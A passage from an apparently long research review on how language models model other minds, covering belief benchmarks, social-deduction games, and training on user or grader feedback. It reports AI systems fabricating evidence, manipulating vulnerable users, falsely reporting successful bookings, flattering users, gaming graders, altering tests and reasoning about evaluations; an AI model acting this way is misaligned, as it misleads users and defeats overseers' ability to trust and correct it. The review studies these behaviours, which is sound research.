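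The models that failed to account for Eve's ignorance when asked about it were better at playing her. This is the reverse of the rock-paper-scissors result, where good predictions accompanied bad play. But Eve's job depends heavily on matching words, so a model can be better at intercepting without being better at representing what Alice believes.

These results suggest that training on mathematics and code helps models work through social problems more carefully, at least when they can finish their reasoning. The results show little sign of a new social skill, but they can't rule one out, because none of the researchers tested a model's social reasoning before and after training it on mathematics alone.

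### Training on questions about beliefs

Several groups have used RLVR to train language models on theory-of-mind questions. These experiments can show whether a model trained on one kind of belief question learns anything general. But success would not show that an understanding of other people's beliefs emerges from unrelated rewards, because the reward depends on getting those beliefs right, much as it did in ToMnet's training.

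In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different combinations of three benchmarks. A correct answer earned 1 point and the correct format earned 0.1. Training on HiToM raised the model's score on that benchmark from 41% to 83%. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, all seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the model before this training scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step.

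On FANToM, the gain from narrow training did not carry over to a different question format. FANToM is a set of conversations that characters join and leave, so some of them miss part of what is said. Training a language model on yes-or-no questions about the characters' false beliefs raised its score on those questions from 27% to 91.5%. When the questions instead asked for a list of the characters who knew something, the trained model scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43% before training.

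The HiToM scores were also strange. Before training, the model scored highest on first-order questions, as a person would. After training on questions of the first three orders, it scored 73% on the first order, 78% on the second, 87% on the third and 94% on the fourth, which was not included in its training. Training another version only on fourth-order questions lowered its first-order score from 66% to 35%. Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model had learned a pattern in how the stories were generated.

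#### A rule that works without tracking beliefs

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal see an apple in a box. Ann leaves, then Ben moves the apple to a bag and leaves, then Cal moves it to a drawer and leaves. Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cal thinks the apple is?

The answer is the box, because that is where the apple was when Ann last saw the others. But you can find it more quickly by taking the first name in the question and reporting where the apple was when that person left. This rule ignores Ben and Cal. It would fail on "Where does Cal think Ann thinks the apple is?", because it gives the drawer. The correct answer is the box, since Cal knows that Ann left before the apple moved.

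This rule gives the right answer to 95% of all HiToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. A model that had learned a similar rule would do especially well on the questions people find hardest, which fits what Sarangi and Salam saw.

Zhong and colleagues checked eight benchmarks for such shortcuts. They had a language model propose simple rules, turned each into a program and flagged the benchmark if a rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also looked for superficial clues in the wording or length of the answers. HiToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi failed, and the first three are the ones Sarangi and Salam trained on.

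Training on a flawed benchmark could make a model worse at other tasks. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its score on that benchmark rose from 62% to 94%, but its HiToM score fell from 44% to 35%. Lupu and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect in Decrypto. An 8-billion-parameter Llama that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind data intercepted 4.0 human codes, compared with 6.3 for the original Llama, although the results varied a lot between runs.

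#### Why another group found that the skill transferred

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reported a more encouraging result. They trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from HiToM-style stories and ExploreToM. The largest model also improved from 55% to 74% on ToMi, a benchmark it had not trained on.

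But ToMi is built much like HiToM. In both, a program generates short stories about people who enter rooms, move objects between containers and leave, so a shortcut that works in one may work in the other. OpenToM has longer, more natural stories, and some of its questions are about consequences, such as whether a character would think a container had become fuller.

Lu and colleagues had doubts about their own benchmarks. The smallest model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 24% to 86%, higher than GPT-4o's 46%. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer also stopped including explanations in their replies. One model's replies became 88% shorter while its accuracy on HiToM nearly doubled, from 41% to 79%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy correct answers, worked about as well as reinforcement learning. So the questions could not have required much explicit reasoning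 about beliefs.

The larger models did keep writing out their reasoning, and it helped another model answer the questions. GPT-4o-mini got 31% of fourth-order questions right on its own and 92% when it could read the reasoning of a trained 7-billion-parameter model. It still got 77% when the final conclusion was removed from that reasoning. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of reusable reasoning about beliefs. It could be, but a written-out shortcut would also help a second model find the answer.

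#### Training on cleaner data

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four benchmarks that passed their check, which included OpenToM and ToMATO. On OpenToM, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46% to 89% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. This is consistent with Sarangi and Salam's flat OpenToM scores, because Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM itself.

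Their tests of transfer are more informative. A model trained by reinforcement learning on only OpenToM's first-order questions scored 74% on its second-order ones, up from 46%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 65%. The researchers also reversed the correct answers by making small changes to the stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and from 83% to 66% for the fine-tuned one, so the first model's answers depended more on the facts that mattered.

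The table compares how well skills transferred to unfamiliar questions. All the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | HiToM | OpenToM | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Sarangi and Salam | FANToM, yes or no | FANToM, lists | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | HiToM-style stories and ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% |
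| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | HiToM | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |

Differences in the data explain most of this disagreement. Models trained on stories with shortcuts learn the shortcut, which helps only where a similar one works. Models trained on cleaner data seem to learn something more general, but only a little. The gain on ToMATO, the only clean benchmark in the last two rows, was 3 percentage points. The larger gain was on ExploreToM, which has its own shortcuts. A check of this kind can also miss any shortcut that the language model doesn't propose.

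### Training by playing against others

Dealing with someone who is trying to mislead you is very different from answering questions about a story. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to play a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them without being seen. When a crewmate reports a body, the surviving players discuss who did it and vote to throw someone out.

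The crewmates received 1 point if they won and −1 if they lost, plus some reward for completing tasks. The untrained model won fewer than 20% of games, and this training improved results considerably. But the trained crewmates were still poor at identifying the imposter.

Sarkar and colleagues also started from a version of the model they had already trained to identify the imposter. Reinforcement learning on the game's reward quickly destroyed that ability, and the model ended up voting for every player with equal probability. They blame the sparse reward. A crewmate can vote correctly and still lose because the others vote wrongly, or vote wrongly and still win, so the result of the game is weak evidence of whether any particular vote was good.

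They fixed this with two additions. The first trained each crewmate directly to name the true imposter, before the discussion and after every message. The second rewarded a speaker for making the other crewmates more certain of the truth:

reward for a message = B(after) − B(before),

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter. Suppose three crewmates give the real culprit probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. After a message, these rise to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. B goes from 0.9 to 1.5, so the speaker earns 0.6.

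Crewmates won about twice as often when training to identify the imposter and a reward for speaking were added to the game's own reward. Most of that improvement came from the training to identify the imposter. The reward for winning taught this model to play better but did not create, or even preserve, knowledge of who was lying. Direct training on the hidden fact did, as in Allchin's experiments with simple machines. A larger model with a better learning algorithm might learn more from the same sparse reward.

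The trained crewmates accused suspects and cited evidence that they often made up. The reward for speaking depended only on whether others became more suspicious of the right player, so a false sighting could earn as much reward as a true one. This counts as deception even though the speaker and listeners were on the same side, because the listeners came to believe in an event that never happened. The untrained model also invented details, so the training may have built on a tendency the model already had.

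Imposters trained with the opposite reward learned to accuse innocent players in the crewmates' style. Crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. The crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games after several rounds in which each side trained against the other.

In early versions, crewmates that all trained together sometimes learned to win without social reasoning, by staying silent during the discussion and voting out whoever spoke. This worked almost perfectly against an imposter that did not know the convention, but would fail if even one teammate was talkative. The convention resembles the private signals that cooks trained by self-play invented in the kitchens with hidden recipes. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed during training.

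### Playing without further training

In the remaining experiments, the models received instructions and then played, with no change to their weights. The results therefore reflect abilities that earlier training had produced.

#### Poker with and without a notebook

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play 20 sessions of Texas hold'em against each other, with 100 hands per session. In half of the sessions, each player could keep a file of notes between hands. The researchers also varied whether the players received advice on poker strategy.

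The researchers graded the players' models of their opponents from 0 to 5. A label such as "aggressive player" was level 2, and a prediction of what an opponent would do in a particular situation was level 3. Level 5 required reasoning about the opponent's view of the player, as in "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". Players with notes reached level 3 or higher in nearly every session, with or without strategy advice. Players without notes stayed at level 0 in all ten of their sessions.

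Players made simple bluffs in 14% to 25% of hands, with or without notes. Lin and Hou counted a bluff as targeted if the player bluffed because it expected that particular opponent to fold. Players made targeted bluffs in 18% of hands when they had both notes and strategy advice, in 12% when they had only notes, and never when they had no notes.

The players without memory may still have been able to model their opponents. Another language model assigned the levels by reading the players' notes, and these players were told not to write any. A player could have thought "he folds to big bets" during a hand and still scored zero. The count of targeted bluffs has the same problem, since identifying one depends on knowing what the player expected.

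Their play is better evidence, but less clear. Players with notes followed a standard cautious-but-aggressive strategy in 67% of opening decisions, compared with 79% for players without notes, which is consistent with adapting to opponents. But their descriptions of opponents pointed in the right direction only 55% of the time, not reliably better than chance, although more unusual opponents tended to get stronger descriptions. Since all the players were copies of the same model, there may have been few real differences to find.

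Claude readily wrote down theories about its opponents when it had somewhere to record them. Those theories probably influenced its play, but it is uncertain whether they helped it win. The trained poker program AlphaExploitem is stronger evidence that memory helps an agent win, because it won less without its record of earlier hands.

#### Reconstructing an opponent's program

In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), a language model watches a hidden program play a game and has to write a program that behaves the same way, which takes more than a vague impression of the opponent. The benchmark has 75 hidden programs across five games, including poker and a game in which snakes compete for food. The model can also write its own opponents, called probes, to play against the hidden program and see how it reacts.

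The score compares the moves of the two programs in the same situations. A distance of 0 means that they always make the same move, and 1 means that they are as different as possible. Starting from a simple program with distance D₀, the model's score is

1 − D/D₀,

where D is the distance for its best attempt in five rounds. If the starting program has a distance of 0.5 and the best attempt gets this down to 0.15, the model has closed 70% of the gap.

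Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap on average, and GPT-5 did best. In the snake game, it noticed that its target had moved up when a program chasing food should have gone left, and it set up situations to find out why. It concluded that the target ruled out unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two routes were equally short.

Probes improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average benefit was concentrated in stronger models. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the average remaining distance fell from 0.26 to 0.20, while GPT-5.4-mini gained nothing on average. Models also wrote more successful programs to beat the target when given their own reconstructions, especially if they were weak at designing strategies unaided.

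This is a much more detailed model of an opponent than the type that a cooking agent has to remember. It can include rules, exceptions and the order in which the opponent applies them. But the targets were programs without beliefs about the language model playing them, so the task didn't require tracking a false belief. Language models also wrote all of the targets, and a model may find it easier to guess how a program behaves if it might have written that program itself. And the models were instructed to work out how the opponent behaved, so the results don't show that they would do so unprompted in order to win.

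#### Accurate beliefs and useful actions in current models

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) returns to the gap between prediction and action with newer models, up to Claude Opus 5.5. One of its tasks was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. A hint's meaning can depend on the convention a teammate follows, so a player has to work out which convention the teammate is using.

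Whether acting on such a belief helps depends on how costly it is to be wrong. Suppose that acting on a correct belief gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one gains ℓ points (negative if it does harm), and ignoring the belief gains nothing. If the player is right with probability a, the average gain is

a + (1 − a)ℓ.

If a player gains 1 point when it is right and loses 1 point when it is wrong, it benefits as long as it is right more than half the time. If it loses 4 points when it is wrong, it has to be right more than 80% of the time. The same accuracy can therefore be good enough in one task and harmful in another.

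It also matters whether teammates make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate in 32% of the cases where it had some evidence, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. If three copies of a model made mistakes independently, the chance of all three misreading the same teammate would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. It fell only from 16% to 9%, because the better model's copies tended to make the same mistakes.

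In Hanabi, one player can often make up for another's misreading, so mistakes are more damaging when players share them. Some teams of Claude models, and GPT-5.4-mini, passed a simple accuracy threshold but did worse when they acted on their beliefs than when they ignored them. In another task, assigning jobs to workers with hidden preferences, damaging mistakes were rare. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have failed the same kind of threshold there in cases where acting on their beliefs helped.

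## Language models that learn what users and graders reward

A language model that learns mathematics from an answer-checking program can earn its reward without modeling anyone. One point per thumbs-up is as simple a rule as one point per correct answer, but the points depend on what a person notices, likes and believes, as they did in the maze where a person in a chair recorded them.

### Finding the users who reward manipulation

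Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. In three of their four tasks, the same model simulated the users and produced their ratings of the chatbot. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini produced the ratings.

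In each round of training, the chatbot held conversations of one or two turns, and the researchers collected those with especially good or bad ratings. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely, and the adjusted chatbot started the next round. The algorithm suits thumbs-up data because it can learn from single rated replies, while some other methods need comparisons between two replies to the same message.

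| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To report a false success, carry on as if nothing had happened or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
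| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot could discover it only through random variation in its replies. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

The false bookings had the effect of deceiving users, but the chatbot didn't need a model of the user to produce them. No user could see the error, so a fixed habit of reporting success was enough. A researcher could test whether the chatbot had learned more than this habit by letting some users see the error and checking whether the chatbot was honest with those users.

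The therapy-like task provides better evidence. Williams and colleagues changed it so that most users rewarded sound advice and a minority still rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. The trained chatbot encouraged that minority and behaved appropriately with everyone else, even when the minority was only 2% of users.

A chatbot may gain little by telling users apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns one point when a reply pleases the user and loses one when it doesn't, and that 2 of 100 users like encouragement. Encouraging everyone earns 2 − 98 = −96 points, and encouraging no one earns 98 − 2 = 96. A chatbot that can tell which users like encouragement earns 100, only 4 points more per 100 conversations than one that encourages no one. In the experiment, training still found a similarly rare opportunity.

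This is an easy case of grade 1. Each conversation began with some background about the user, so the chatbot didn't have to work out the user's type from their behaviour over many rounds. The background implied that the manipulable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

The chatbot still learned to target the manipulable users when the researchers left out the information that these users were gullible, so the targeting didn't depend on prior knowledge that gullible people are easy to manipulate. It may simply have learned which background details predicted that a user would approve of encouragement.

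Williams and colleagues also let one version of the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The chatbot had not written out its reasoning during training, so the reasoning may be a justification for behaviour that training had already made likely, even though it looks like planning. The researchers warn against treating it as a reliable account of how the chatbot reached its reply.

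Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. When 2% of users were manipulable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original, presumably because the tests didn't contain the details that triggered its harmful behaviour. Ordinary safety data had little effect on the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some tasks but led to subtler manipulation in others.

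### What simulated users cannot show

The researchers decided what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would give a thumbs-up to the same treatment. Williams and colleagues call the advice task unrealistic because it assumed that users who took the risk would have a good experience. They argue that the results matter if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies, since the chatbot can find those users.

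But real users of this kind could be harder for a chatbot to identify. One language model wrote the backgrounds of both groups, using a different instruction for each, so the groups may have differed more consistently than real people do. A real person might also hide their vulnerability, reveal it only after weeks of conversation, or reward encouragement one day and resent it the next. Because Llama models usually played both the chatbot and the user, the chatbot may have learned to get good feedback from Llama in ways that would not work on a person.

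Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. A model usually has no information about the individual paid evaluator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on evaluators in general. A user's messages, however, reveal personal details, so a model can learn what works on particular kinds of people.

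Training on real users' reactions can also teach a chatbot much cruder habits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to receive more "love" reactions. Users often gave these as they ended a conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said it repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, even though no one would approve of it there.

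### Training to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for a whole audience. In each contest, a model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two campaign statements for a candidate, or two social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who wrote their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the majority's choice.

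The researchers also trained versions that had to predict the 20 people's thoughts as well. Adding this explicit model of the audience helped little beyond learning from its choices. Averaged over the two models they trained, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the versions that predicted thoughts won 50.2% of direct contests in sales, 51.2% in elections and 51.6% on social media against versions that had learned only from choices.

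Even so, the other versions may not have learned a model of the audience from its choices alone. Everyone in the audience saw the same messages, so a language model could not tailor them to individuals. It could win with a style that appealed to the majority, and it could learn such a style without representing anyone's thoughts. Llama's new sales pitches, for example, won about 56% of contests against its old ones, whichever way the researchers had trained it.

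GPT-4o flagged messages that were misleading or otherwise harmful. The table shows the percentage flagged before training, after training on the audience's choices, and after training on both choices and thoughts.

| Type of message | Qwen: before | Qwen: choices | Qwen: choices and thoughts | Llama: before | Llama: choices | Llama: choices and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
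| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The rates rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and message type, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Only Llama's rate of social media disinformation fell. In one sales pitch, a trained model falsely claimed that a watch case was made of silicone. In a post about a bombing, another raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80.

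El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which make these changes sound larger. The most striking, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing.

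They also asked real people which of two sales pitches would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so training on a simulated audience did make the model's pitches more appealing to people. Deception can explain very little of this gain if GPT-4o caught most of the misleading pitches. Training raised the share of misleading pitches by only about 0.3 percentage points, so even if every additional one had won, the model's win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points. The falsehoods look more like a side effect of a livelier style than the reason for the gain.

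### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Something similar happened in a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

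The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In OpenAI's usual pre-release checks, the model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. The users' approval was especially weak evidence because OpenAI had just trained the model to get users' approval.

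Unlike the experiments with simulated users, this case involves real ones, but the cause of the change is less clear. The update also altered how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer training data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode does not show that GPT-4o had learned to recognise which users wanted flattery, because being more agreeable to everyone would have been enough to earn more approval. OpenAI saw cases in which the memory feature made flattery worse, but it had no evidence that this was a general effect.

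### How often a model reasons about its grader

When models are trained on mathematics and code, the grader is usually a program, such as a set of tests that code has to pass. If the tests are incomplete, a model can get more reward by working out what they check.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for this kind of reasoning in OpenAI's o3. They studied versions saved during part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They ran each version on a range of tasks and used another language model to flag what they call "metagaming", which is written reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that was not part of the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fix some code might write about whether hidden tests will run after it finishes.

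Remarks in the broad category became more common during training, both in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and in difficult engineering tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted a narrower category, remarks that identified the situation as an alignment test. These rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in alignment tests, although this stage of training included no such tests. They stayed at zero in the engineering tasks.

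In one test, the model had to decide whether to falsify records that would otherwise lead to a penalty. Its reasoning about oversight increased steadily during training while the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't simply a result of writing more.

In another test, the researchers' instructions told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above a certain threshold. As training went on, the model remarked on being evaluated much more often. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would prevent deployment, they found no such increase. The model apparently reasoned more about the evaluation when doing well would have an unwelcome result.

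Reasoning about graders was rare in ordinary use. In recent samples, the researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies to the public. The samples came from different models, so the rates can't be compared with each other or with the test results.

Safety training had uneven effects. In the record-keeping test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples in the last version before safety training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test where a high score would prevent deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether, in the record-keeping test, the model had stopped reasoning about graders or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

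Models' actions, as well as their writing, show signs of this interest in graders. During training, o3 increasingly searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

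### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The paper changes those beliefs and measures the effect on behaviour, because this dependence is hard to judge from written reasoning. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or mention a belief that doesn't affect what it does.

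Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would write code in a particular style because the grader likes it. In Python, a program can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop, and the choice often makes no difference to the result. The researcher makes two copies of the model and trains each to predict the text of thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers comprehensions and users who prefer loops. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researcher calculates

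gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them).

If the copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero.

The documents have to give the grader and the users opposite preferences. In early attempts, when Højmark and colleagues taught models about only one party's preference, the models assumed the others shared it. A model that wanted to please users might then have written comprehensions because it thought users, like the grader, preferred them. The documents also never describe how an AI behaves, so the model has no example to imitate. Because the beliefs come from training, the task contains no statement about the grader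 that the model might recognise as a test.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think that this version's training did not work well, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. They may be right, but the method's score for a single model is less trustworthy than a change in score between two versions of the same model.

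They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They included the law as a comparison because it has little relevance to a coding model.

Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other three parties grew in the grader's favour during training. The gaps among those three changed much less, so o3 had not just become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets, including the short Python tasks, and mixed on the other two.

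#### Breaking a promise

In a test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned from its documents that the grader rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
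|---|---|---|---|
| Early in capabilities training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in capabilities training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For coding style, Højmark and colleagues measured gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. The early gap in the table is about 0.7 in log-odds and the late one about 4.2, so the difference between the two versions is large whether gaps are measured in log-odds or in the rates themselves.

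The late version had already been breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from the documents. So believing that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behaviour, while believing that the grader wanted honesty made it far more honest. Both beliefs made the early version more honest, perhaps because the documents discussed honesty so much. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, even when OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. The record-keeping test showed a similar pattern.

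Two other models provide an independent check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded them for code that passed tests, and they had learned to pass by altering the tests. This training increased the average gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had also thought that gpt-oss-120b learned more from the training.

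The evidence that ordinary capabilities training has this effect comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. Such changes would make the size of any one gap uncertain, but they wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew so much more for the grader than for anyone else.

### Has the model learned about the grader?

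There are three ways to read these results. Reinforcement learning may have taught o3 something new about its graders. It may instead have led o3 to use ideas about graders that it had already learned from human text. Or the talk of graders may be a way of writing that has little effect on what o3 does.

One of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests gives some support to the idea that the model's reasoning about oversight and rewards doesn't affect its behavior. The model privately answered a survey about future upgrades, then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that could refuse those upgrades. Such reasoning increased during training, but the model misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. The reasoning could still have affected individual decisions if it made the model more honest in some cases and less honest in others.

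However, this explanation fails in general. Højmark and colleagues measured what models did, without relying on what they wrote, and found that behaviour changed with beliefs about the grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes acted to satisfy it without mentioning it. In an example from the shorter account of this research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data next to the request revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

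It is harder to tell whether training gave the model new knowledge or made it use old knowledge more. The basic idea of a grader surely came from text, which is full of exams, marking schemes and software tests. In its reasoning about tests, o3 also mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose term for anything to do with AI safety. It could hardly have learned that name from a program that only marks code as right or wrong.

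The experiments with opposite beliefs fit this reading well. The researchers gave the early and late versions of o3 the same documents about the grader, and the tendency to act on that information grew during training. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the late version had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this didn't account for the change. If they are right, training made o3 more inclined to do what graders reward. The experiments can't show that training also made o3 better at working out what graders reward, because the researchers supplied that information.

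Some of what o3 wrote suggests that training did add something. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight or scoring outside the task's story, a usage it is unlikely to have copied from ordinary text. It also considered a wider range of possibilities for what a task might reward, but it did not necessarily pick the right one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can recognise a test and still be wrong about which behaviour earns the reward.

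The best evidence of a learned representation comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. Linear probes showed that the model's internal activity distinguished training tasks that were easy to exploit from those that were not, and this distinction became stronger during training. When the researchers altered the internal activity that represented the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so it was using this information. However, reinforcement learning may have only strengthened a representation that the model already had.

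A test with unfamiliar graders could help settle the question. Researchers could show versions of a model from early and late in training how a new grader had scored some answers, then ask each version to predict the grader's next scores. If the later version predicted them better, and a general improvement in reasoning didn't explain the difference, then training had made it better at modelling graders. If both versions predicted equally well but only the later one changed its answers to suit the grader, then training had mainly rewarded it for using an ability it already had.

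## Experiments on people: what makes an AI system persuasive or manipulative

A chatbot raising money for flood relief could influence people in several ways. It could infer that one donor grew up beside a river and talk to her about that. It could use a general pattern in how people behave, such as their tendency to give more when they hear what a pound buys. Or it could try a million messages and repeat the ones that brought in money, without any model of why they worked.

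A chatbot can influence someone by modeling that person, by using general knowledge of what sways people, or by trial and error at scale. Only the first requires it to know much about the person it is talking to. Experiments on people can help show how much each method contributes.

### Steering choices with a fitted model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people's choices in simple games. They first trained a small recurrent network, the learner model, on records of people playing when nobody was trying to steer them. It learned to predict a person's next choice from their previous choices and rewards. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning, because training against real people would have taken far too long.

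In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would win. It had to make each square win exactly 25 times over the game, so it couldn't favour one. During training, it earned a reward whenever the learner model chose a target square.

The 157 people who then played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares offered the same number of wins. In simulations, the adversary let the player find wins on the target early. Once the player was likely to choose the target again, the adversary used up the other square's wins without the player seeing them.

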